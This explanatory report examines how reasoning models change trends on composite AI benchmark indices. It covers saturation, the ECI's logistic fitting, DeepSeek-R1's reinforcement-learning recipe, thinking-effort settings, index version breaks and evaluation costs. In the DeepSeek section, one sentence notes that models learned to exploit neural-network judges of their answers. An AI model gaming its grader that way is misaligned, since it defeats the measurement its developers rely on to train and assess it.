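# How reasoning models change measured capability trends on composite benchmarks

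## What composite indices and reasoning models are

A composite index of AI capability combines each AI model's results on many tests into a single score. Researchers use these indices to measure how fast AI improves over several years, which no single test can show. Scores on the best-known index have risen faster since 2024 than they did before. The acceleration began at about the time developers released the first reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

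### Benchmarks and why they wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs for a model to fix. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right, and scores can be compared because every model is tested on the same tasks.

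A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a narrow band of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and a far worse one both score 0% on a hard test, while a good model and an excellent one both score 100% if the test is easy enough for them. Over several years, the best scores on any one benchmark therefore stay flat, climb steeply and flatten again, even if the underlying progress is steady. An analyst who took that curve for the pace of AI progress would see an acceleration and then a stall, both of which are artifacts of the test.

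Saturation is the upper flat stretch, where the best models score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. Benchmarks saturate quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The post set aside two standard mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, because frontier models did too well on them, and used the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school students. By the spring of 2026 Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) listed the AIME among the tests on which models had reached or approached the human baseline. It also reports that the best model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025.

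*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The paper defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. To measure how close the top models are, the paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²). A value near 1 means the top five scores are too close to distinguish statistically.

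The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. For a 500-question benchmark on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, this gives an index of about 0.92 (very high saturation), whereas using all 500 questions gives about 0.17 (low). The two versions rank benchmarks similarly (the rank correlation is 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same category. The index is also high whenever the top models' scores are close together, even if those scores are low, so some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated rather than saturated. The finding that many benchmarks no longer separate the leading models is well supported, but the figure of "nearly half" is less certain.

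Keeping the questions secret does not obviously help. The study found no meaningful difference between public and private test sets, but it included only four private ones.

### What a composite index adds

A composite index joins many short-lived benchmarks into one long scale. This report relies most on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. Epoch AI says the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It links models through the benchmarks they share. Suppose an old model and a middling one both have scores on an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both have scores on a hard test. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second test is, which puts the old and new models on a common scale even though they have no test in common. A statistical model borrowed from educational testing estimates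 all the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together.

Each component benchmark is useful over only a limited range of capability. Epoch AI estimates that a model's expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, the same rise takes about 35 points. The ECI scale is set by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The best models therefore gained 20 points in less than fourteen months, which is more than the whole useful range of ARC-AGI.

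Those two anchor values are arbitrary. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and warns that only differences between models' scores are meaningful, and that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Similarly, a rate such as ten points a year can be judged fast or slow only by comparison with another rate on the same index. As a rough guide to size, when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

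The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a set of evaluations that its publisher runs itself. The set is fixed within each version of the index. This method is easier to understand than statistically linking different benchmarks, but the publisher replaces the set from version to version as the tests no longer distinguish well between models.

Any such index covers a long period by reducing capability to a single number, which Ho and colleagues concede is "over-simplified". A model that excels in one specialty can receive a low ECI. An index also has the faults of its component benchmarks. If developers tune their models to the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, the index rises along with the benchmark scores.

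### How reasoning models differ from their predecessors

Developers built the language models of 2023 in two stages. In pre-training, a model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers shape it into a useful assistant, largely by using people's ratings of its answers. Users found that such a model did better on hard problems when they told it to think step by step. But according to a primer by Epoch AI, asking a model like the original GPT-4 to think for longer brought sharply diminishing returns.

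Reasoning training is the extra training that removes much of this limit. OpenAI said little about its own method beyond naming large-scale reinforcement learning, that is, learning by trial, error and reward. The fullest public account comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek-AI's preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the procedure for the experimental version, R1-Zero:

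1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning first and its answer last.
2. A program checks the answers. For mathematics it compares the final result with the known one; for code it runs the program against test cases. A second reward, which carries the same weight as correctness, goes to attempts that mark off the reasoning from the answer in the required format. Nobody grades the reasoning itself.
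3. Each attempt receives a value equal to its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with positive values become more likely and those with negative values less likely.

If only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, correctness provides no signal, so the problems have to be ones the model solves only some of the time. DeepSeek repeated the cycle for 10,400 steps with 32 problems in each. It did not use a second neural network to judge the answers to reasoning problems, because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges.

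R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The reward did not depend on length, but longer attempts were right more often, so the training favoured them. The model began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for general use, went through further stages that made its reasoning readable and broadened its skills.

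The Epoch AI primer cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, whereas leading developers often spend tens of millions of dollars pre-training one model.

Reasoning training also makes it worthwhile to use more computation on each answer. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and the number of tokens it writes is a rough measure of it. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more test-time compute. On average, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from the same period. o1's score rose to 83% with no further training when OpenAI generated 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one. A reasoning model's score therefore depends on both its training and how much computation the evaluator allows.

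### Hybrid models and thinking effort

The first reasoning models were separate products from ordinary models. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced what the company called the first hybrid reasoning model on the market, which combined the two. Users can choose whether it answers immediately or thinks at length first. Programmers who use the model through Anthropic's API can also cap its thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000.

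A cap like this is one form of thinking effort, the setting that limits how much test-time compute a model can use on a question. Other developers offer named levels. Benchmark results are therefore listed under names such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)", and each score is for the model at that setting.

A hybrid model with its thinking switched off has still had reasoning training. In Epoch AI's benchmark runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20.

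### When the change came

Reasoning models went from novelty to norm in less than a year. These are the ones that Epoch AI identifies up to the end of February 2025:

| Release date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | OpenAI |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
| 21 January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google DeepMind |
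| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | OpenAI |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic |

By mid-2025 nearly every frontier release was a reasoning model. A frontier model here is one that scored higher on the index than every model released before it. DeepSeek-R1 does not qualify on the ECI because o1, released a month earlier, scored three points higher. When analysts compare reasoning and non-reasoning models, they apply this rule within each group, so GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, counts as a non-reasoning frontier model even though o1 already had a higher score.

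### The finding and the questions it raises

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Taken at face value, these figures mean that progress on the index has become more than twice as fast.

The change may not be real, because the two rates are estimated from 13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning models, and every score except the two anchors has a margin of error. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also found that the best score was rising almost twice as fast as before, but dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. Either that estimated date is imprecise or something other than reasoning models started the acceleration.

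A trend line that bends when reasoning models appear doesn't show that reasoning training caused the bend, because developers changed several things within the same few months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists greater computation at use, heavier reinforcement learning and the appearance of reasoning tokens. It also calls the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models "not a perfectly clean dichotomy". Isolating the effect of reasoning training requires comparing models that differ in as little else as possible.

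The acceleration may not hold outside benchmarks, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and benchmarks tend to use the same sort of task. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, all three concentrated in mathematics and programming. It found none on the fourth, built from WeirdML, though that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. In OpenAI's first comparison, human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks.

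## How an index turns many benchmark scores into one number

A rate such as 14 points a year depends on the gaps between models' scores as well as their order. Two indices can rank models in the same order while only one shows progress speeding up. The ECI and the Artificial Analysis index determine those gaps differently.

### The formula behind the ECI

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows from three numbers:

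score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, close to 0% when its capability is far lower, and close to 100% when it is far higher.

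The slope reflects how much a test's questions vary in difficulty. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive over a narrow range of capability. Questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range, but only a few of them fall at any one level, so the results are noisier.

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and o1's at 2.28. On an invented benchmark with slope α = 3 and difficulty D = 2.0, GPT-4o's predicted score is σ(3 × (1.77 − 2.0)) = σ(−0.69), or about 33%, and o1's is σ(3 × (2.28 − 2.0)) = σ(0.84), or about 70%. On an easy benchmark with the same slope and D = 0, both models' predicted scores exceed 99%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of more than 35 percentage points on the first benchmark and less than half a point on the second.

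The table applies the formula to five models. The capabilities come from Ho and colleagues, and the other columns are this report's calculations. The last column uses the ECI conversion explained below.

| Model | Capability C | Score if D = 2.0 | Score if D = 0 | On the ECI scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 23% | 99.2% | 125 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 33% | 99.5% | 129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 36% | 99.6% | 130 |
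| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 70% | 99.9% | 141 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 88% | 100.0% | 150 |

The formula can also be used to calculate a model's capability from its score on a benchmark whose slope and difficulty are known. On the invented benchmarks, a rise from 50% to 51% takes 0.013 units of capability, whereas a rise from 98% to 99% takes 0.23. An error of one percentage point therefore shifts the capability estimate about 17 times as much near the top as in the middle, so the fit depends mostly on scores in the middle range.

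### Fitting every score at once

In practice nobody knows the slopes, difficulties or capabilities in advance. Ho and colleagues estimated all of them together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The procedure is a least-squares fit:

1. Set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. Use the formula to predict each of the 1,324 scores.
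3. Square the difference between each prediction and the real score, and add up the squares. Add a small penalty for large parameter values, which discourages extreme estimates.
4. Adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to make the total smaller, and repeat until it stops falling.

A computer finishes the fit in a few seconds, but the data are sparse. About four in five of the 6,802 possible pairings of model and benchmark have no score, and the average model has only seven scores. The fit depends on models scored on both older and newer benchmarks.

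The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, yet Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rose roughly in a straight line over time. This counts in the method's favour, because the steady rise comes from the scores rather than from an assumption about progress. The formula also predicts scores reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.81).

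The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so researchers have to choose them. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves each C − D unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is halved and every slope is doubled. Ho and colleagues set the scale using WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, by fixing its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. A model with a capability of 0 would therefore get 50% on WinoGrande.

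### From raw units to ECI points

Epoch AI rescales these raw values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper's fit, their raw values are 1.81 and 2.65, a gap of 0.84, so one raw unit equals about 24 ECI points. Ho and colleagues estimate frontier progress at 0.55 raw units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. By this report's calculation, that is about 13 ECI points a year, with a range of 11 to 16.

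By the same conversion, a slope of α = 3 means that a model's expected score on the invented benchmark rises from 20% to 80% over 22 ECI points, compared with 13 points for ARC-AGI and 35 for WeirdML.

Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85. On their fitted line, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 raw units of capability, or 4.5 ECI points, which is close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 5. Agreement between the index and METR's time horizons will be weaker evidence in future, because Epoch AI now uses those time horizons as an input to the index.

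A change of units cannot create or hide an acceleration, because it multiplies the slopes before and after by the same factor. The choice of anchors has a subtler effect. The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is fixed at 20 points in every version of the fit, so progress in the rest of the history is measured relative to that gain. Suppose new results widened the raw gap between the two anchors from 0.84 to 0.94 without changing the raw scores of older models. Progress before Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then be about a tenth slower in ECI points, even though no older model had been retested.

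Smaller changes are routine because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so each new batch of results can slightly move the scores of models whose own results have not changed. Epoch AI also reserves the right to revisit the anchors. Anyone who publishes an ECI trend should therefore give the date of the data and not combine scores downloaded at different times.

### Preparing the scores

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index's current fit uses 59 benchmarks, up from 38 in the paper and 41 in an earlier overview, and gives scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the remaining 14, which include older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, it relies on the model developers' own reports.

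Developers may report only their best results. Epoch AI's own runs and the independent leaderboards reduce this problem because they include unfavorable results. Scores for older models depend more on developers' reports. If those reports overstated performance, they would raise the early part of the trend line and make the later speed-up look smaller than it was.

Before the fit, Epoch AI makes two corrections so that every benchmark runs from 0 to 100%. The first adjusts for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the results to make that score zero. A raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about 47%.

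The second correction accounts for faulty questions. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the questions in Tiers 1–3 and 40% of those in Tier 4 had errors. If a model can earn credit only on the valid questions, it can score at most 57% on Tiers 1–3, so Epoch AI counts 57% as full marks, and a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. Without this correction, a model that answered every valid question correctly would appear stuck near the middle of the curve, and progress in mathematics would seem to stall as models ran out of valid questions to solve.

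The ECI excludes benchmarks that produce Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses against each other, because these ratings have no natural 0% or 100%.

### New benchmarks and split benchmarks

The fit is least reliable for the newest and hardest tests. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates their difficulty, because few models have done well on them and most results lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

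A score near zero is weak evidence of how difficult a test is. Suppose GPT-5, with its capability of 2.65, scores 1.7% on a new test. A slope of 3 and a difficulty of 4.0 would explain that result, but so would a slope of 6 and a difficulty of 3.3. At 0.55 units a year, the two difficulties differ by more than a year of frontier progress. Once several models score in the middle range, the fit can distinguish between the two explanations. Until then, if the fit overestimates the test's difficulty, it could also overestimate the capability of the first model that does well on it, which will usually be the newest point on the trend line.

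One way to express this uncertainty is to estimate a range for each parameter. The LessWrong post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the model to produce a distribution of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best estimate.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. A model's score on a benchmark counts as one observation in the fit, even if it averages many questions, as with MMLU's roughly 16,000. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would therefore roughly double its weight, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, even though the models' answers would be the same. Fitting to individual questions would solve this, but many benchmarks do not publish results at that level.

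The index, for example, includes FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 as separate benchmarks. The tiers differ in difficulty, so the second score adds information, but a model that is unusually good at advanced mathematics benefits twice. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models improved most. A different mix of tests could therefore give a smaller jump.

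### How the Artificial Analysis index works

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has no hidden capability to estimate, only a weighted average to compute. Artificial Analysis gives these weights for version 5.0.1, released in November 2026:

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work (25%) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for long business projects | 15% |
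| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make code changes good enough for a project's maintainer to accept | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out technical tasks from a command line | 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks from a command line | 15% |
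| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts (10%) and avoid made-up answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions in many subjects | 10% |

The publisher has since moved to version 5.0.2, which still has nine evaluations.

Most of the calculation is a weighted sum. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode 2.0, which has a weight of 15%, so that benchmark contributes 6.9 of the model's 58 points.

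AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a fraction with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000, treating values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, which is worth 9.8 index points. Elo ratings drift as new models join, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index.

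This design has three advantages over the ECI: every model takes the same tests under the same rules, no formula has to fill in missing scores, and anyone can trace a score back to its parts. Its drawback is that replacing any test changes the scale.

### How version changes reset the scale

Versions 1.0 to 1.3 of the index covered January 2024 to February 2025, the period in which the first reasoning models appeared. Version 2.0 followed on 11 February 2025. In August, version 2.1 replaced two older mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, with AIME 2025 and IFBench, which tests instruction following. Version 2.2, also in August, added a test of reasoning over long documents. Version 3.0, in September 2025, added two tests of agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions.

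The largest visible break in the index came with version 4.0 in January 2026. The best models' scores fell from 73 on the previous version to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. They fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced three tests that these models had nearly mastered with three much harder ones. DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 had scored about 97% on AIME 2025, one of the removed tests, but only 11.6% on CritPt, one of the new ones. A chart that connects the two versions therefore shows a 23-point fall even though the models did not get worse.

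The changes came faster during 2026. In June, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1, which removed IFBench because it was saturated and switched to harder agent tests. Version 4.2, announced on 4 September, dropped GPQA Diamond for the same reason. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the index. Version 5 raised that weight to 60%.

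Several models have scores under more than one version of the index. These scores come from the publisher's launch note for Claude Fable 5, its announcements of versions 4.1, 4.1.1, 4.3 and 5, and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The differences between scores were calculated for this report.

| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
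| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 (v4.0, June 2026) | 60 (v4.1, June 2026) | −5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 (v4.1, July 2026) | 47 (v4.3, September 2026) | −12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (v4.1.1, August 2026) | 51 (v4.3, September 2026) | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (v4.3, September 2026) | 57 (v5.0, October 2026) | +4 |

The best published score was 73 at the end of 2025, 50 in January 2026, 65 in early June, 60 a week later, 63 in August, 53 in September and 58 in October. If these scores are read as one series, AI appears to have been less capable in October 2026 than ten months earlier.

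Adding or subtracting a constant does not make scores from different versions comparable, because a new version can raise one model's score and lower another's. When the index moved from version 4.3 to 5.0, GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points, while GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, fell from at least 42 to 32. The change of tests widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. The easier tests may have hidden some real difference, but the widening is not evidence of how fast either group improved that autumn.

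Changes to grading can also shift scores. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade answers on three tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

People who use the index for research have found ways around these breaks. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language-model designs, stores the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and records the date of each download. On 2 November 2026, 87 models in his gallery had an Artificial Analysis page, but only 15 of them had a version 5.0 total. A new version can therefore include too few older models to show a long trend, at least at first.

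Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, needed a measure of capability that was consistent over more than two years. The published composite's scale changes at each revision, so they instead fitted a single capability scale to the individual benchmark results, much as the ECI does. They also used a chain-linked index, a method from price statistics that joins successive versions into one series. Artificial Analysis itself launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

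### What each design does to the shape of a trend

Even within one version, an average of test scores reflects the pattern of its component tests, whose scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as capability grows. If capability rises from 1.0 to 3.5 in equal steps of 0.5 units, and the only test is the invented benchmark with α = 3 and D = 2.0, the scores are 5%, 18%, 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%. The equal steps in capability look like progress that speeds up until the third and fourth models and then nearly stops.

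An average of nine tests bends less than the score on a single test, because the tests do not all become easy at the same time. But the average still has a maximum, and it flattens as models approach that maximum. Version 5.0 is currently far from that point. On the seven tests that report a simple percentage, the best scores at launch ranged from 33% to 78%. Models in that range are on the steep part of the curve, so scores will probably rise quickly for a while and then more slowly, even if the underlying rate of progress stays constant.

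The ECI has no maximum and is designed to avoid this flattening. With a slope of 3, a rise from 50% to 55% on a benchmark adds 1.6 ECI points, and a rise from 90% to 95% adds 5.9. This adjustment is right if the logistic curve describes the benchmark correctly, but otherwise the error distorts the trend. For example, if 4% of the questions are faulty and nobody has noticed, the highest possible score is 96%. The rise from 90% to 95% should then add about 15 points instead of 6, so the index would understate progress among the strongest models. Leaked answers and other faults that push scores up would make it overstate progress.

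Checks on a model ranking are unlikely to catch such errors. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated the quality of AI models on a similar hidden scale. The main estimate was that prices for models of equal quality fell by 0.73 log points a year. Zhu then excluded benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions during training. The ranking barely changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year because the distances between the models had changed. The same mechanism applies to the ECI, although the size of the effect does not carry over because Zhu measured prices. A claim that the ECI has accelerated therefore needs to be tested by removing the doubtful benchmarks, refitting the index and measuring the slope again.

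## Choosing which models, settings and dates to plot

A trend line depends on which scores the analyst plots and on what dates, and refitting the index doesn't test those choices. One model may have results at five levels of thinking effort, under three dated versions, with several defensible release dates. Most of these choices have little effect compared with the gap between 6 and 14 points a year, but a few favour reasoning models and need more care.

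### Thinking effort

Epoch AI gives each model its highest score on each benchmark, whatever thinking effort or hosting company produced it. Artificial Analysis lists every effort level as a separate entry. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results for OpenAI's model of that name on version 5 of the index:

| Thinking effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
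|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Medium (the default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |

Raising effort from low to max adds 14 points and uses 5.3 times as many output tokens. Artificial Analysis puts the cost per task at $1.42 for low effort and $6.24 for max.

Epoch AI uses the best score to capture the upper end of what a model can do. The best score is also less likely to be affected by bugs and instabilities at the companies hosting the model. Epoch AI found that these are the largest source of evaluation errors, and they usually lower scores.

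Plotting each model's best setting is a problem because developers keep raising the top setting. Epoch AI's December 2025 table labels GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 "high" and GPT-5.2 "xhigh". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both from 2026, go up to "max". If OpenAI had released the same Astra model three times, with effort capped at medium, then high, then max, a best-setting chart would show scores of 52, 55 and 57. The five-point gain would be real for a customer willing to pay for it, but it would come entirely from more test-time compute.

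Taking the best of several runs also inflates scores through luck. If a model is equally good at five settings and each result has a random error of 2 percentage points, the best of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A non-reasoning model with one setting doesn't get this increase. Because Epoch AI picks the best setting separately for each benchmark, a model's ECI may also reflect a combination of settings that no user can select.

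Plotting every model at its default effort would avoid these problems, but developers set defaults as a product decision and can change them. Effort names aren't a common unit either, because models at the same named effort can generate very different numbers of tokens. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), both models score 53 at max effort, but Astra generates 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 5.1 generates 78,000.

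METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of the money spent on the test. The best score is then the score at very high spending, which is well defined only if the score eventually stops rising. Dubach, in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, compared settings on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Opus 5's score levelled off, staying near 63 between xhigh and max. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 59 to 61 at its top setting, while its cost per task rose by half.

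METR's alternative is to fix a target score and find the lowest spending at which each model reaches it. Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra (max) the same score of 42 on version 4.3 of its index, at $0.25 and $1.40 per task respectively. METR's method is a good way to measure falling cost but a poor way to measure rising capability. It gives no result for a model that cannot reach the target, and it does not separate the price of tokens from the number used.

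For a capability chart, plotting each model at its best setting is the more sensible choice, as long as the analyst publishes the tokens or cost beside each score. Plotting every setting separately produces a vertical column of points at each release date. A line through the record scores uses only the top of each column, but a regression through every point would fall as developers added cheaper settings. The worst choice is to use different settings for different models. Plotting older models at their highest effort and newer ones at their default makes progress look slower than it was, and the reverse exaggerates it.

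### Test budgets and evaluation costs

Evaluators also limit how much a model can write. Artificial Analysis lets non-reasoning models write at most 16,384 tokens but gives reasoning models the maximum their developer allows. A reasoning model with a 128,000-token maximum can therefore write almost eight times as much. The higher limit is practical because a reasoning model cut off before it finishes reasoning may return no answer, and the lower limit probably has little effect on non-reasoning models' scores on short questions. On long tasks, though, the different limits may account for part of any score gap between the two groups.

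Agent tests also limit the number of turns, the steps in which a model acts and sees the result. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis raised the limit from 100 to 250 turns on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. The limit on AA-Briefcase, which is in the current index, is 500. If an evaluator raises a limit without rerunning the older models, the new models' scores include the benefit of the extra turns, and that benefit looks like progress on the chart. Artificial Analysis applies the same limits to every agent within one version of its index. The ECI is more exposed to this problem because many of its scores come from outside leaderboards with their own rules.

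Reruns are rare partly because reasoning models are expensive to test. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports what Artificial Analysis spent on seven benchmarks in 2025:

| Model | Type | Cost of the seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Reasoning | $2,767 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hybrid | $1,485 |
| o3-mini (high) | Reasoning | $345 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | $141 |
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | $109 |
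| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Non-reasoning | $81 |

OpenAI's o1 generated about 44 million tokens, eight times as many as GPT-4o's roughly 5.5 million. Each o1 token also cost more, so the total cost was 25 times as high. Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, or $433 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 non-reasoning models, or less than $30 each.

Agent tests have since pushed costs higher. The output tokens for one run of GPT-6 Astra at max effort cost about $2,700, at $50 per million. The run also used 1.68 billion input tokens, 31 times the output. Astra's cost per task at max effort rose from $3.26 on version 4.3 to $6.24 on version 5, so even a cost trend has to be measured on a fixed set of tests.

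Other evaluators report similar costs. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software problems that include images, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs with nine models. The article also cites a finding that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the software that ran the agent.

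These prices affect how often each model is run. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, where each run is short. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of computer use, ran each model once at its highest effort. A run on an earlier version of that test could cost thousands of dollars. Newer points on a trend line therefore rely more on single runs at top effort than older points do.

### Versions, variants and renamed models

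Developers often release a new model under an old name. Epoch AI merges results only if the name and release day both match, so its September 2026 table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice, with scores of 130.0 for the June 2024 version and 134.3 for the October version. That 4.3-point gain came without a new version number, while GPT-5.1 had a new number but scored 0.4 points below GPT-5.

Merging the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro would change the list of record scores. Google DeepMind released versions in March, May and June 2025, which scored 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8. If an analyst merged them under the March date, the record for that month would rise by at least 1.2 points because of a version that wasn't released until June. If the analyst used the June date, Gemini 2.5 Pro would drop off the list because OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.1 in April.

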